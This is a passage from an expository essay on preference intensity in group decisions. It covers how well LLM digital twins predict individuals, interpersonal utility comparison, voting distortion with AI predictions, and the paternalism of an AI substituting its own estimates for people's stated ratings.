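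Zhang and Ma repeated the earlier twin test with other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The models guessed too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. For predicting personality, a selection of relevant facts about a person worked nearly as well as the full record, while demographics worked much worse. So the choice of what to ask may matter more than the length of the record. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that on the Psych-201 benchmark, giving an ordinary chat model a description of the person did not improve predictions about individuals.

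LLM digital twins can reproduce a group's behaviour closely without distinguishing its members. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, looked at 12 classic experiments that compare people under two conditions. In one, which tests whether the wording of a choice changes what people choose, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between person and twin was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028. The researchers calculate that even in the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, unlimited twins would add only as much precision as recruiting about 7% more people.

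### How close the tests come to intensity

Most of these tests measure how well a model predicts a person's answer, and an answer on a scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favour" mixes orientation with intensity. A model given only people's party could predict strong support for gun control from every Democrat and strong opposition from every Republican. Its predictions would correlate well with the real answers but would not distinguish the Democrats who care about gun control from those who don't.

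In Ahn and colleagues' study, the twins recovered about a quarter of the lasting, question-specific variation on ten questions about whether participants supported particular policies, but less than a hundredth on 29 questions outside that task. Policy views therefore seem to be among the easier things to predict from a personal record. But part of that quarter, perhaps most of it, could come from correctly predicting which side people were on.

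A better test would compare only people on the same side. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on a survey of 1,056 Democrats and Republicans. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party and how "evolved and civilised" they thought its supporters were, and guessed how the other party's supporters would answer. The researchers chose this survey as a favourable case, because a person's party bears directly on the answers. They measured whether models could identify who gave higher ratings among people of the same party.

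The best of six models, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.222, compared with 0.190 for the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini and 0.017 for the smallest model. Once knowing which side people were on no longer helped, even the best model explained only about 5% of the differences. These were feelings about parties, and some were guesses about other people's feelings, so the result may not apply to a choice between two flood plans.

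The strength of a view seems harder than its direction, both for people to report consistently and for models to predict. In the interview study, participants' answers two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.88 on yes-or-no questions and 0.76 on questions with ordered answers. For simulations using the interview and surveys, the correlations with participants' answers were 0.76 and 0.64. The comparison between question types is limited because the two types cover different subjects, and an ordered answer can be about how often someone does something instead of how much they care. These correlations are also estimates for underlying attitudes, which tend to be higher than correlations between the ticked answers, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.2 from the twins.

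### Grading models on stated answers

Nearly all of this research treats people's stated answers as the truth and scores models against them. If sixty people exaggerate and tick "a great deal", a model that correctly predicts "a little" is marked wrong sixty times. A model gets a perfect score only by reproducing the stated answers, exaggeration included, so this kind of test can show that inference is as good as asking, but not that it is better.

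The same answers also go into the models. A twin starts from what a person has said about themselves, and fine-tuned models also learn from what other people have said. If loyal partisans overstate how much they care about their party's issues, their twins will probably overstate it too. This undermines the argument that inference could avoid the distortions of stated intensity.

To avoid this circularity, researchers need a standard outside the survey, such as the donations and letters that Cavaillé and colleagues collected. The closest equivalent in these studies is a set of games that Park and colleagues' participants played for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with someone else or contribute to a common pot. Interviews and surveys had greatly improved predictions of survey answers, but they didn't improve predictions of these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average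 error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and surveys added. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have produced an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90, so they weren't choosing at random. The simulations tended to pick whichever choice earned the most money, and people often didn't.

Sharing money in a game isn't the same as caring about a policy, so this doesn't settle how well a model would predict sacrifices for a cause. In a fairer test, people would rate how strongly they feel about several issues, and a model would predict those ratings without seeing them. Researchers would then compare how well each set of ratings predicted what people gave up months later. If the model's ratings predicted this better, that would support inferring intensity in a way a survey can't, at least for anyone who accepts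 sacrifice as the measure of caring.

### When people disagree with themselves

A model could be more accurate than a stated answer, even when researchers grade it on stated answers, because people's answers vary from month to month. After subtracting the average for each question, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the answers people gave about four weeks apart. A model that perfectly captured each person's lasting view, but not the random variation, would have a correlation of about 0.78 with any one answer, so it would predict next month's answer better than this month's answer does.

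No model tested comes close to that. The twins' correlation on the same panel was about 0.23. Asking someone once works much better, and averaging two answers would raise the correlation to about 0.68 if the random changes in their answers are independent.

Inconsistency is a problem for stated intensity too. If the forty say 3 this month and many of them would say 2 next month, the weight depends partly on when somebody asked. Much of the random change cancels out in a total across forty people, but not for one person dividing their own credits, or for a neighbourhood of three households that has to outweigh the rest of a street.

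## Comparing intensities between people, and what errors do to the decision

To add up people's answers, a group has to know whether one person's 6 means the same as another's, even if the answers are stable and a model predicts them all correctly. A resident who has lived through a flood may reserve 6 for things that could kill someone and rate the loss of a bus route 3, while a neighbour who gives 6s more readily may rate the same loss 6 but mind it less.

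People's choices can't show whether one person's preferences are stronger than another's. If we multiply all of someone's utilities (here, how strongly the person favours each option) by ten, they still prefer the same options. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) estimates how much weight a person gives to different criteria. Weights of 3 and 1 put every outcome in the same order as weights of 30 and 10, so the paper scales them to add up to 1, which here gives 0.75 and 0.25. This is harmless for describing one person's ranking, but when someone adds up several people's numbers, the scaling affects whose preferences count for more.

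### Arrow's doubts and Harsanyi's reply

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can compare two people's satisfactions, because nobody can look into another person's mind. Kenneth Arrow agreed, and in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) he wrote that such comparisons had hindered attempts to define clearly what is best for society. He then examined what a group could decide from its members' rankings alone.

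Suppose three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no consistent order. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method based only on rankings can always give a consistent group order, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only people's views on that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator.

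Many theorists conclude that good group decisions need some comparison between people. Arrow objected that he didn't know where the numbers would come from. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, quote his later remark about utilities: "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi offered an approach that uses gambles to measure preferences in numbers that can be added. Suppose a woman prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Then B is 70% of the way up from C to A on her scale, so the gambles give cardinal information and not just an order.

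*The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models for people who disagree, summarises Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem assumes that each person chooses consistently between gambles, that society does the same and treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles if everyone in it is. Under these assumptions, the only suitable measure of social welfare is the sum of individual utilities.

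This is a good reason to add utilities up, but it doesn't tell us how to compare one person's units with another's. We could put one person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and another's on a scale from 0 to 5 without changing which gambles either would choose. Critics also question whether utilities derived from gambles are the right ones to add. A cautious person may turn down a gamble because they dislike risk, regardless of how they feel about A and C.

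People often compare intensities in everyday life, for example when they give up a seat to someone who needs it more. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen argues that theorists can legitimately compare utilities between people when evaluating voting rules. Lehtinen adds up utilities under realistic assumptions about how people vote, and concludes that strategic voting is beneficial. But someone running a real vote has to estimate people's utilities, which a theorist can simply assume.

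### Equal totals, equal ranges and equal budgets

The usual fix is to give everyone's numbers the same overall size. There are several ways to do this, and they can disagree.

Suppose six people rate three projects from 0 to 6, and their town can afford only one. With equal totals, we divide each person's ratings by their sum. With equal ranges, we rescale each person's ratings so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. With equal budgets, each person has one credit to spend under quadratic voting, and we assume people cast votes in proportion to their ratings.

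| | Raw ratings of A, B, C | Equal totals | Equal ranges | Equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two people | 6, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| One person | 4, 5, 4 | 0.31, 0.38, 0.31 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.53, 0.66, 0.53 |
| Each of three people | 0, 4, 5 | 0, 0.44, 0.56 | 0, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0.62, 0.78 |
| Group total | 16, 17, 19 | 2.31, 1.72, 1.97 | 2, 3.4, 3 | 2.53, 2.54, 2.87 |
| Winner | C | A | B | C |

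A wins under equal totals because the three people who like both B and C have to split their weight between them. B wins under equal ranges because one person's slight preference for B is scaled up to count as much as anyone's. C wins under equal budgets, partly because two moderate bundles of votes use less of the budget than one big one.

Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same total also makes the result depend on where the scale starts. If the person who answered 4, 5, 4 had written 0, 1, 0, the gaps between the projects would be the same, but their preference for B would count thirteen times as much.

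If sixty people prefer A with intensity 1 and forty prefer B with intensity 3, giving everyone's scores the same range removes the difference in intensity. With only two options, each person's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so A wins by 60 to 40.

Equal budgets can have the same effect. Suppose everyone has 100 credits to divide between this decision and one about library hours. The forty don't care about the library, so each casts 10 votes for B. The sixty care equally about both decisions, so each casts about 7.1 votes for A. A wins by about 424 to 400. The budget measures what share of a person's concern goes to each decision, so it can't show that the forty have more at stake overall.

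One can defend each of these fixes as a fair rule about how much say people should have. But they all assume that people's intensities are equal in some respect, and nobody has checked that they are.

### One model scoring everyone

An AI might seem to avoid this choice by scoring everyone itself. A single model could read what every resident wrote about A and B and give similar scores to people who described similar losses. This would be like having one examiner mark every essay instead of letting students mark their own by their own standards. The model could also correct for people who rate everything highly, though some of them may really care more about everything.

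This argument applies only to a model that judges how much people care. A digital twin predicts the number its person would have written, so the twin of the neighbour who gives sixes freely would give them freely too. Adding up the twins' answers would therefore have the same problem as adding up the people's own.

A model that judges everyone applies one standard, but it is the model's own. Its scores imply how much losing a view matters compared with, say, losing a bus stop, and that depends on its training and instructions. Suppose one model scores the sixty at 1 and the forty at 3, while another scores them at 1 and 1.4. The first model's scores favour B and the second's favour A. Both models are consistent and put people in the same order. They can also predict everyone's choices equally well, because rescaling a person's utilities doesn't change what they choose, so no record of those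 choices could show which model is right.

Consistency also doesn't prevent bias. If a model treats vivid writing as a sign of strong feeling, it will consistently score a blunt farmer below an eloquent lawyer who cares just as much. Averaging over thousands of farmers and lawyers wouldn't remove this error.

### The search for a common unit

Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that two people's units of utility are difficult to compare because there is no "outside thing" that both people could measure. Caradonna and Raines have tried to define what would qualify. In their theory, people's utilities are comparable if some change to the situation raises everyone's utility by the same amount, whatever the situation was before.

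Money could serve as a common unit for comparing intensities between people if an extra dollar always added the same amount to everybody's utility. The unit can also be more abstract, such as 1% more of every good or a slightly better chance in a lottery. Units must add up, so that adding two and then three has the same effect as adding five.

Some groups have no such unit. For example, two people may have identical preferences but utility scales that stretch in different places, so no single change raises both utilities by equal steps. People's preferences may also conflict so much that no change would please them all. If only the chance of getting A instead of B could vary, the sixty would want it to rise and the forty would want it to fall. They would need something else that they all wanted, such as money, before their intensities could share a unit.

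Caradonna and Raines prove that when a common unit exists, a planner who accepts conditions much like Arrow's and uses only the comparisons that the unit justifies must add up the utilities. But there are often several possible units, and they can lead to different decisions.

They show this for gambles over money prizes, where everyone agrees that more money is better. If the unit is a fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, adding up utilities is equivalent to giving everyone's utilities the same range before summing. If the shift is between other prizes, the result is Harsanyi's sum with different weights on different people. If the unit is a proportional increase in the chance of every prize but the worst, adding up utilities is equivalent to maximising the Nash product, which is the product of people's gains over the worst outcome. For a varied enough group, these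 methods and mixtures of them are the only possibilities.

Adding people's gains can favor a different plan than multiplying them. Suppose one plan gives two people gains of 9 and 1, and another gives each of them 4. If we add the gains, the first plan wins 10 to 8. If we multiply them, the second wins 16 to 9.

Caradonna and Raines also compare two taxes that raise the same revenue from three households. Two households each have an income of 1 and spend 20% and 50% of it on the first of two goods. The third has an income of 2 and spends 80% of it on that good. The households spend more on the first good overall, so a lower tax rate on it raises the same revenue. Measured as proportional changes in everything a household consumes, their losses total 0.65 if the first good is taxed and 0.88 if the second is. With a standard money measure, the losses total 1.55 and 1.31, so the second tax looks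 better. The money measure gives more weight to the third household's losses, partly because that household has twice the income.

Caradonna and Raines call the money total incoherent, because no common unit could produce it. The proportional unit involves a judgement too, since it treats a 1% gain as equally important to a rich household and a poor one. Caradonna and Raines offer a test of whether a set of utilities can consistently be treated as sharing a unit, but they don't claim that their units capture what people actually feel. Developers could in principle apply the test to a model's scores, if the model scored many slightly different situations and not just A and B. Scores that failed the test shouldn't be added up, and someone would still have to justify the unit for scores that passed.

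### Known rankings and predicted intensities

Once a group has settled on a scale, it can ask how much it might lose by not knowing people's intensities or by getting them wrong. When the sixty outvote the forty, the best option has twice the total utility of the one chosen. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest value this ratio can take across all possible votes and all the utilities that fit them. A rule that always chose the best option would have a distortion of 1.

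Without any limit on utilities, distortion would be infinite, because the forty might care a million times as much as the sixty. Researchers therefore often assume that each voter's utilities for all the options add up to 1. Under this assumption, the distortion of any rule that uses only rankings and no randomness grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options. Plurality voting, which picks the option with the most first choices, does as well as any such rule, up to a constant factor.

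*Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) studies voting rules that use everyone's true ranking together with a prediction of their values. The prediction could come from an AI or from the voters themselves, who may misjudge their own values. A rule's consistency is its worst ratio when the prediction is right, and its robustness is its worst ratio when the prediction may be wrong. Lower numbers are better for both.

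Suppose 100 people, 25 in each of four neighbourhoods, are choosing one of five sites for a clinic. Everyone ranks the site in their own neighbourhood first and the site in the town centre second. The prediction is that everyone values their top two sites at a half each and the other three at zero.

| What voters really value | Central site | Each neighbourhood site |
|---|---|---|
| Their top two sites equally, as predicted | 50 | 12.5 |
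| Only their first choice | 0 | 25 |

The ballots would be the same whether the prediction is right or voters value only their first choice. A rule that follows the prediction picks the central site, which is the best choice in the first case and worthless in the second. A rule that picks a neighbourhood site always provides some value, but only a quarter of what was possible if the prediction is right.

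Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that every rule that doesn't use chance faces this trade-off. With *m* options, any such rule that limits the damage from a wrong prediction must sometimes do *m* − 1 times worse than the best option even when the prediction is right. With five options, that is 4 times worse.

A prediction that gives only the best option, without any values, is weaker still. Suppose it names the central site, but the rule picks the north site in case the prediction is wrong. The 25 people in the north may value all five sites equally at a fifth each, while the other 75 value their top two at a half each. The north site is then worth 5 and the central site 42.5, 8.5 times as much. As the number of options grows, a rule using this kind of prediction can improve on plain rankings by at most a constant factor, unless a wrong prediction is allowed to do unlimited damage.

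Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues propose a rule with an adjustable level of trust. For each option, it adds up the predicted values of the voters who rank that option first. It then makes a shortlist of every option whose score is at least 1/*λ* of the highest, and picks the one on the list with the most first choices. The number *λ* can be anything from 1 to *m*, and a lower *λ* means more trust in the prediction. With five options, the rule has these guarantees:

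| *λ* | Worst ratio if the prediction is right | Worst ratio if it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 125 |
| 2 | 10 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |

When *λ* is 5, the shortlist always includes the option with the most first choices, so the prediction has no effect and the rule is the same as plurality voting. Trusting the prediction more improves the first guarantee and weakens the second in the same proportion. Provably, no rule that avoids randomness can beat this trade-off by more than a constant factor. These are worst-case upper limits, and most elections would go much better. When the prediction is partly wrong, the limit rises in proportion to the size of the error.

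The rule avoids disaster by never picking an option that nobody ranks first. In the clinic example, it would never choose the central site, even if the prediction were perfect. This is a serious drawback, because one of the main reasons to use prediction was to find compromises that suit many people.

The group can soften the trade-off by tossing a coin. On heads, it picks the option with the highest predicted total, which for the clinic is the central site. On tails, it uses the best rule based on rankings alone, which picks a neighbourhood site. If the prediction is right, the average result is 31.25 (half of 50 plus half of 12.5), compared with a best possible 50. If voters value only their first choice, the average is 12.5, compared with 25. So on average the group gets at least half of what it would have got by knowing in advance whether to trust the prediction.

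A group with more faith in the model could weight the coin towards trusting its prediction. But the guarantee holds only on average, so it wouldn't help a town that builds just one clinic and happens to trust a wrong prediction.

Predictions are safer when a group divides separate things among its members, such as garden plots, than when it chooses one outcome for everyone. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that a rule can then find the best division if the prediction is right and, even if it is wrong, match the best worst-case guarantee from rankings alone, up to a constant factor. This works because some division with the highest predicted total always gives at least one person their first choice, so the real total can't fall to zero.

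These results assume that the AI gets everyone's ranking right and only the intensities wrong. They also assume that everyone has the same total intensity, so nobody in the model can care more about everything than anyone else does.

### How shrunken estimates hurt intense minorities

In the sixty-against-forty case, suppose a model correctly scores the majority at 1 but shrinks the minority's intensity from 3 to 1.4. A then wins, and the group ends up with a total of 60 when it could have had 120.

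Some wrong results do less harm than this. If the forty's true intensity is 1.4 and a model estimates it at 1.6, B wins by mistake, but its true value is 56, compared with 60 for A. Small errors near the tipping point of 1.5 can easily change the winner, but the group as a whole loses little. Large errors can do much more harm, whether the model understates what a minority has at stake or greatly exaggerates it.

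Under-dispersion, which most of the digital twins showed, can turn an intense minority's win into a win for a mild majority, but never the reverse. Suppose a model pulls everyone's score towards the group average of 1.8. If it halves each person's distance from the average, the forty get 2.4 and the sixty get 1.4, and B still wins by 96 to 84. If it keeps less than 37.5% of the distance, A wins. If it keeps none, the result is the same as in an ordinary majority vote.

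To estimate how much of the real difference between the camps remains in the predictions, we multiply the predictions' spread, as a share of the human spread, by their correlation with real answers. With figures like those for Ahn and colleagues' twins, 63% and 0.23, about 14% of the difference would remain. If the model's other errors were the same in both camps, A would win by about 101 to 79. Stretching the predictions to the full human spread would leave 23% of the difference, and A would still win, by about 97 to 83.

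At worst, this failure gives the same result as equal votes, which arguably makes it safe. But the forty would then lose while officials told them that their stakes had counted.

A town could check for shrinkage by asking a random sample of each camp how much they care. If answers within a camp typically vary by about one point, 25 people are enough to estimate the camp's average with a typical error of about 0.2 points. This would easily distinguish an average of 3 from 1.4, but not 1.6 from 1.4. The town could use the averages to correct the model's totals, or use them instead of the model.

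### What a few honest answers are worth

One honest number from each voter can reduce distortion about as much as a correct prediction. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which asking each voter for the value of a single option was enough to make distortion grow in proportion to the number of options instead of its square. The rule proposed by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues achieves the same when it relies fully on a correct prediction, and it uses only the predicted value of each voter's first choice. In the earlier work, asking each voter somewhat more questions kept distortion below a fixed limit, however many options there were.

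Voters find it hard to express the intensity of their preferences in numbers, so Abbaszadeh and colleagues study a simpler ballot, on which voters rank the options and mark any strong preference for one over another. In their example, Alice and Bob both rank pizza above steak and burgers. Ordinary rankings treat them alike, although Alice's preference is mild and Bob, a vegetarian, can eat only the pizza.

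The model places voters and options at points in space and measures how bad an option is for a voter by the distance between them. Distortion is the ratio of the total distance to the chosen option to the smallest possible total. With rankings alone, no rule can guarantee a ratio below 3 unless it uses chance. A gap between consecutive options in a voter's ranking counts as strong when the preferred option is at most half as far away as the next one. If voters mark every strong gap, and everyone has one either between their first and second choices or between their second and third, the guarantee improves to 2.5. No rule without chance could guarantee less than 2 in that case.

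The guarantee weakens if a few voters have no early strong gap. It is about 2.7 when they make up 5% of the electorate, and back to 3 at 12.5%. The proof ignores these voters' ballots, which would be hard to justify to them.

Marking also has to be compulsory. If people may leave strong gaps unmarked, the general guarantee returns to 3, because an unmarked ballot no longer shows that someone's preference is mild. Even when marking is voluntary, ignoring the marks people do make can at least double the worst-case ratio with four options and the same threshold.

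For two options on a line, Abbaszadeh and colleagues give a rule that works out the worst ratio for each option and picks the option with the smaller one. Suppose the forty mark their preference for B as strong and the sixty leave theirs unmarked. Applied to our hundred people, the same reasoning gives these figures:

| What the ballots record | Worst ratio if A wins | Worst ratio if B wins | Choice |
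|---|---|---|---|
| Plain votes | 2.33 | 4 | A |
| Compulsory strong marks | 2.33 | 1.54 | B |
| Optional strong marks | 2.33 | 2.75 | A |

With compulsory marks, the forty get their way without anyone having to say how many times more strongly they care than the sixty. A blank from each of the sixty matters as much as the forty's marks, because it shows that the majority doesn't care strongly too.

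Ge and colleagues, who model voters as arrows, show that a pollster could in principle work out the whole distribution of preferences, and not just which options are divisive, by asking each voter one question about strong preference and varying the options from voter to voter. The method works for almost any definition of "strong", but it has some blind spots, and the researchers leave open how many voters a pollster would need. If each voter instead answers two plain comparisons, the number of voters needed to estimate how divided people are grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in which options differ.

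Neither method solves the problem of comparing intensities between people. Ge and colleagues give every arrow the same length, and Abbaszadeh and colleagues treat a given distance as equally bad for everyone. Both methods also depend on honest answers. If the sixty falsely marked their preference for A as strong, A's worst ratio would fall to 1.5, B's would rise to 2.75, and A would win again. There is no penalty for marking a gap as strong, so this ballot gives people the same reason to exaggerate as an agreement scale does.

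## Paternalism: what people say they want or what the model judges good for them

People can also understate how much they have at stake without trying to mislead anyone. Suppose the hundred people must choose between resurfacing a car park that sixty of them use (A) and curing the damp in a block of flats where the other forty live (B). The drivers rate the strength of their preference at 1. The tenants have put up with the damp for so long that they honestly rate theirs at 1.2, so A wins by 60 to 48. An AI that had read the medical research on damp might put the tenants' stakes at 3, and B would then win by 120 to 60. The tenants would get their repairs, but only because the AI had replaced their rating with its own estimate.

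### From what Rosa would say to what is good for her

Suppose Rosa is one of the forty tenants and the others are like her. An AI could estimate four things about her and call any of them her preference intensity.

| What the AI estimates | Example of its reasoning | Rosa's intensity |
|---|---|---|
| What she would say | She gave the damp a low rating in earlier surveys | 1.2 |
| What she would choose | She spends two evenings a month scrubbing off mould | 1.4 |
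| What she would want if informed | She doesn't know that damp can worsen her son's asthma | 2 |
| What would be good for her | Dry homes improve people's health, whether or not they ask for them | 3 |

B needs an intensity above 1.5 to win. The decision therefore changes when the AI switches from estimating what Rosa would say or do, which somebody could check, to estimating what she would want if she were different.

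*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) goes through a similar list of aims for an AI, starting with literal obedience. King Midas suffered because he got exactly what he asked for, so an AI needs to understand more than a person's words. It can use people's behaviour as a guide where nobody has given instructions, but people also choose things that harm them and, as the political tweets showed, engage with things they would rather not see. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that behaviour isn't a sufficient guide, because the preferences behind it may be misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances.

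Estimating informed preferences removes mistakes of fact, but a rational and well-informed person can still want something self-destructive. Aiming at well-being avoids this problem but requires a definition of well-being. Gabriel thinks disagreement about the definition is fairly narrow, since most people accept that it includes health, shelter and education. But the tenants and drivers could agree that shelter matters and still disagree about whether Rosa's number should be 1.4 or 3.

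### Where paternalism begins

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one party acts paternalistically towards another by interfering with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the first party believes this will be good for them.

An AI that wrongly predicts what Rosa would say or choose makes an error, but it isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for her own good. Paternalism becomes possible when the AI acts on what she would want if informed, without informing her. This would be weak paternalism, which corrects people's mistakes about how to get what they want. An example is requiring seat belts for someone who values safety above convenience. If the AI acts on what would be good for Rosa, whatever she values, it can be strongly paternalistic, which means overriding a person's aims. An example is requiring a helmet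 for a motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in his hair than be safer.

Raising Rosa's number doesn't obviously interfere with her liberty, though, because she wanted the repairs anyway. The drivers lose, but the AI didn't overrule them for their own good, so their complaint is about fairness. It would be more clearly paternalistic if the AI counted a smoker's vote against a tobacco tax as a tenth of a vote because he would be healthier if he lost. The same would be true if it took credits Rosa had put on a playground and moved them to the damp for the sake of her lungs. She would still be voting for and against the same things, but her votes would no longer reflect her priorities.

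An AI might depart from what people want for reasons unrelated to their own good. Gabriel notes that people have preferences about their neighbours' private lives, and that some want to see others fail. Weighting these preferences by intensity would give the most hostile people the most influence. An AI that ignored them would be protecting other people, which needs a different justification from paternalism.

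Whether using an AI's estimate interferes with people also depends on what they were entitled to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a father who doubts that one child can handle money, so he bequeaths it to a sibling to spend on that child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it's hard to say that the father interfered with anything. Similarly, an official who consults the tenants and then uses an AI's estimate hasn't clearly taken anything from them, unless someone promised that their own answers would count. Replacing a vote with an estimate is different, because the vote belongs to the voter.

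### Why the estimates look alike from outside

The AI outputs a single number whichever of the four things it estimates. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains that a reward function, the score that developers train an AI to maximise, could encode any of Gabriel's aims, depending on how developers obtain it. A method that learns from behaviour tries to find the preferences that people's choices reveal, while one that also tries to correct for cognitive biases might count as an attempt to find informed preferences.

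An AI can't tell from behaviour alone how much to correct for irrationality, because a smoker's purchases look the same whether he badly wants cigarettes or is merely addicted. It therefore has to assume how irrational people are. That assumption determines how far the AI may depart from what people actually do, even though it can look like a technical setting.

A claim about what someone would want if informed is also hard to refute. If Rosa objects that 2 is too high, the operator can reply that she hasn't seen the research. If she reads the research and still says 1.2, the operator can reply that she hasn't really taken it in.

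An AI that reproduces Rosa's own answer perfectly may still have influenced that answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system's success at satisfying expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects people's agency or shapes what they come to want. Suppose a housing app told Rosa every week that her flat was no worse than most. Her rating might fall to 1.2, and the app could then predict it correctly.

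### People who ask for little because they expect little

The best case for departing from what people say concerns adaptive preferences. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defines these as preferences formed in response to circumstances, typically by scaling back desires to what is probable or possible. The philosopher Jon Elster's example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objected that such preferences aren't autonomous, because circumstances produced them without the person choosing to change.

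The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with poverty and injustice. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone raised in comfort. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), which applies the idea of adaptive preferences to young people who had rejected higher education, notes that all three critics think deprivation distorts people's assessments of their own well-being.

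The fox's change of mind reverses the direction of its preference. Rosa's case is milder and probably easier to miss, because she still prefers the repairs, but less strongly. When asked, she reports an intensity of 1.2. Her behaviour may not help much, since she stopped complaining to the landlord years ago, and a digital twin built from her answers would repeat them. Measuring happiness wouldn't solve the problem either. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that adaptive preferences are a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of well-being.

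Understatements like Rosa's all go in the same direction and come mostly from people who are already badly off, so a system designed to help people with more at stake could end up giving those people less weight.

Still, Rosa's low rating could have several explanations. She may want the repairs badly but think it's pointless to ask. She may have stopped wanting them because nothing ever changed. Or she may not mind the damp much and care more about other things. Her rating would be the same in each case, so an AI would have to guess which was true. Breakey observes that few commentators would dismiss adapted preferences altogether, and Elster himself distinguished the fox from a person who deliberately learns to want less. An AI that assumed all poor tenants want more than they say would treat them as worse judges of their own lives than rich tenants.

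### Asking differently, informing people or guaranteeing a minimum

If Rosa thinks asking is pointless, better questions may be enough. Survey designers could ask what she would give up in return for guaranteed repairs, or what sort of flat she would want for her son when he grows up. They could also ask how many rooms have mould and how many days of school he has missed. The evidence would then come from Rosa herself, though somebody would still have to turn her answers into a weight.

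Another reply is to inform Rosa first. The philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. Under soft paternalism, we may stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, but we must let him cross if he knows and still wants to. By the same reasoning, the town should tell Rosa about the asthma and what the repairs would involve, ask her again, and use her answer even if it's still 1.2. She might also value being asked for its own sake, even if a model could guess her answer well.

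Deliberative polls do this on a larger scale. They survey people, give them balanced information and a chance to discuss it, and survey them again. Giving the information to simulated people would be much cheaper, but two recent tests suggest that current models are bad at predicting how people respond.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used a 2019 poll of 526 US voters. They gave five language models 13 demographic facts about each voter and had the models answer questions as that voter before and after reading the briefings. On five statements about the opposing party, the real voters became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile by 0.50. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, hostility fell by five to seven times as much as it did among people. DeepSeek V3's simulated voters hardly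 changed. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. So even when simulated voters shift in the same direction as real ones, the shift may have little to do with the information.

These statements were about opponents rather than policies. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, moving in the opposite direction from people on only 12 of 47. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) examines a real policy decision from 2017, when a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for finishing them was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue, and 59.2% after three days of deliberation.

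Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated citizens from real survey records and ran them on six models. Initial support for continuing the reactor project ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. Reading summaries of both sides' arguments lowered support in five of the six models, by up to 28 percentage points. After a simulated debate, most of the simulated citizens in every model favored abandoning the reactors. A government that followed any of the models would have cancelled a project that informed citizens wanted to continue.

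*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes a survey question about how important it is to people that AI agents change their minds only when the person they represent would. The Korean simulations didn't meet that standard even for the group as a whole. The models were at a disadvantage in this comparison, because each simulated citizen came with only five background facts, and the real panel also heard from experts and questioned them. Simulations built from long interviews might do better.

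Deliberative polls aren't a perfect standard either. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares models' influence on people's views with that of such polls, but acknowledges that a model's influence might sometimes be better, for example when it provides information that the poll left out. A briefing also might not undo the effects of years of low expectations on someone like Rosa.

A guaranteed minimum can be set without estimating Rosa's desires. Nussbaum proposes a list of central human capabilities, which are things everyone should have a real opportunity to do or be. If the law required every rented flat to be dry, the tenants wouldn't need to outweigh the drivers, and nobody would have to decide whether the true strength of Rosa's preference was 2 or 3. Somebody has to write the list, and it will override some people's preferences, including those of people who would rather deny certain opportunities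 to others. But the list can be public and the same for everyone, unlike an AI's private correction to Rosa's answer. The list can't settle choices above the minimum, such as whether to build a playground or extend the library's hours.

### Delegates and trustees on US policy votes

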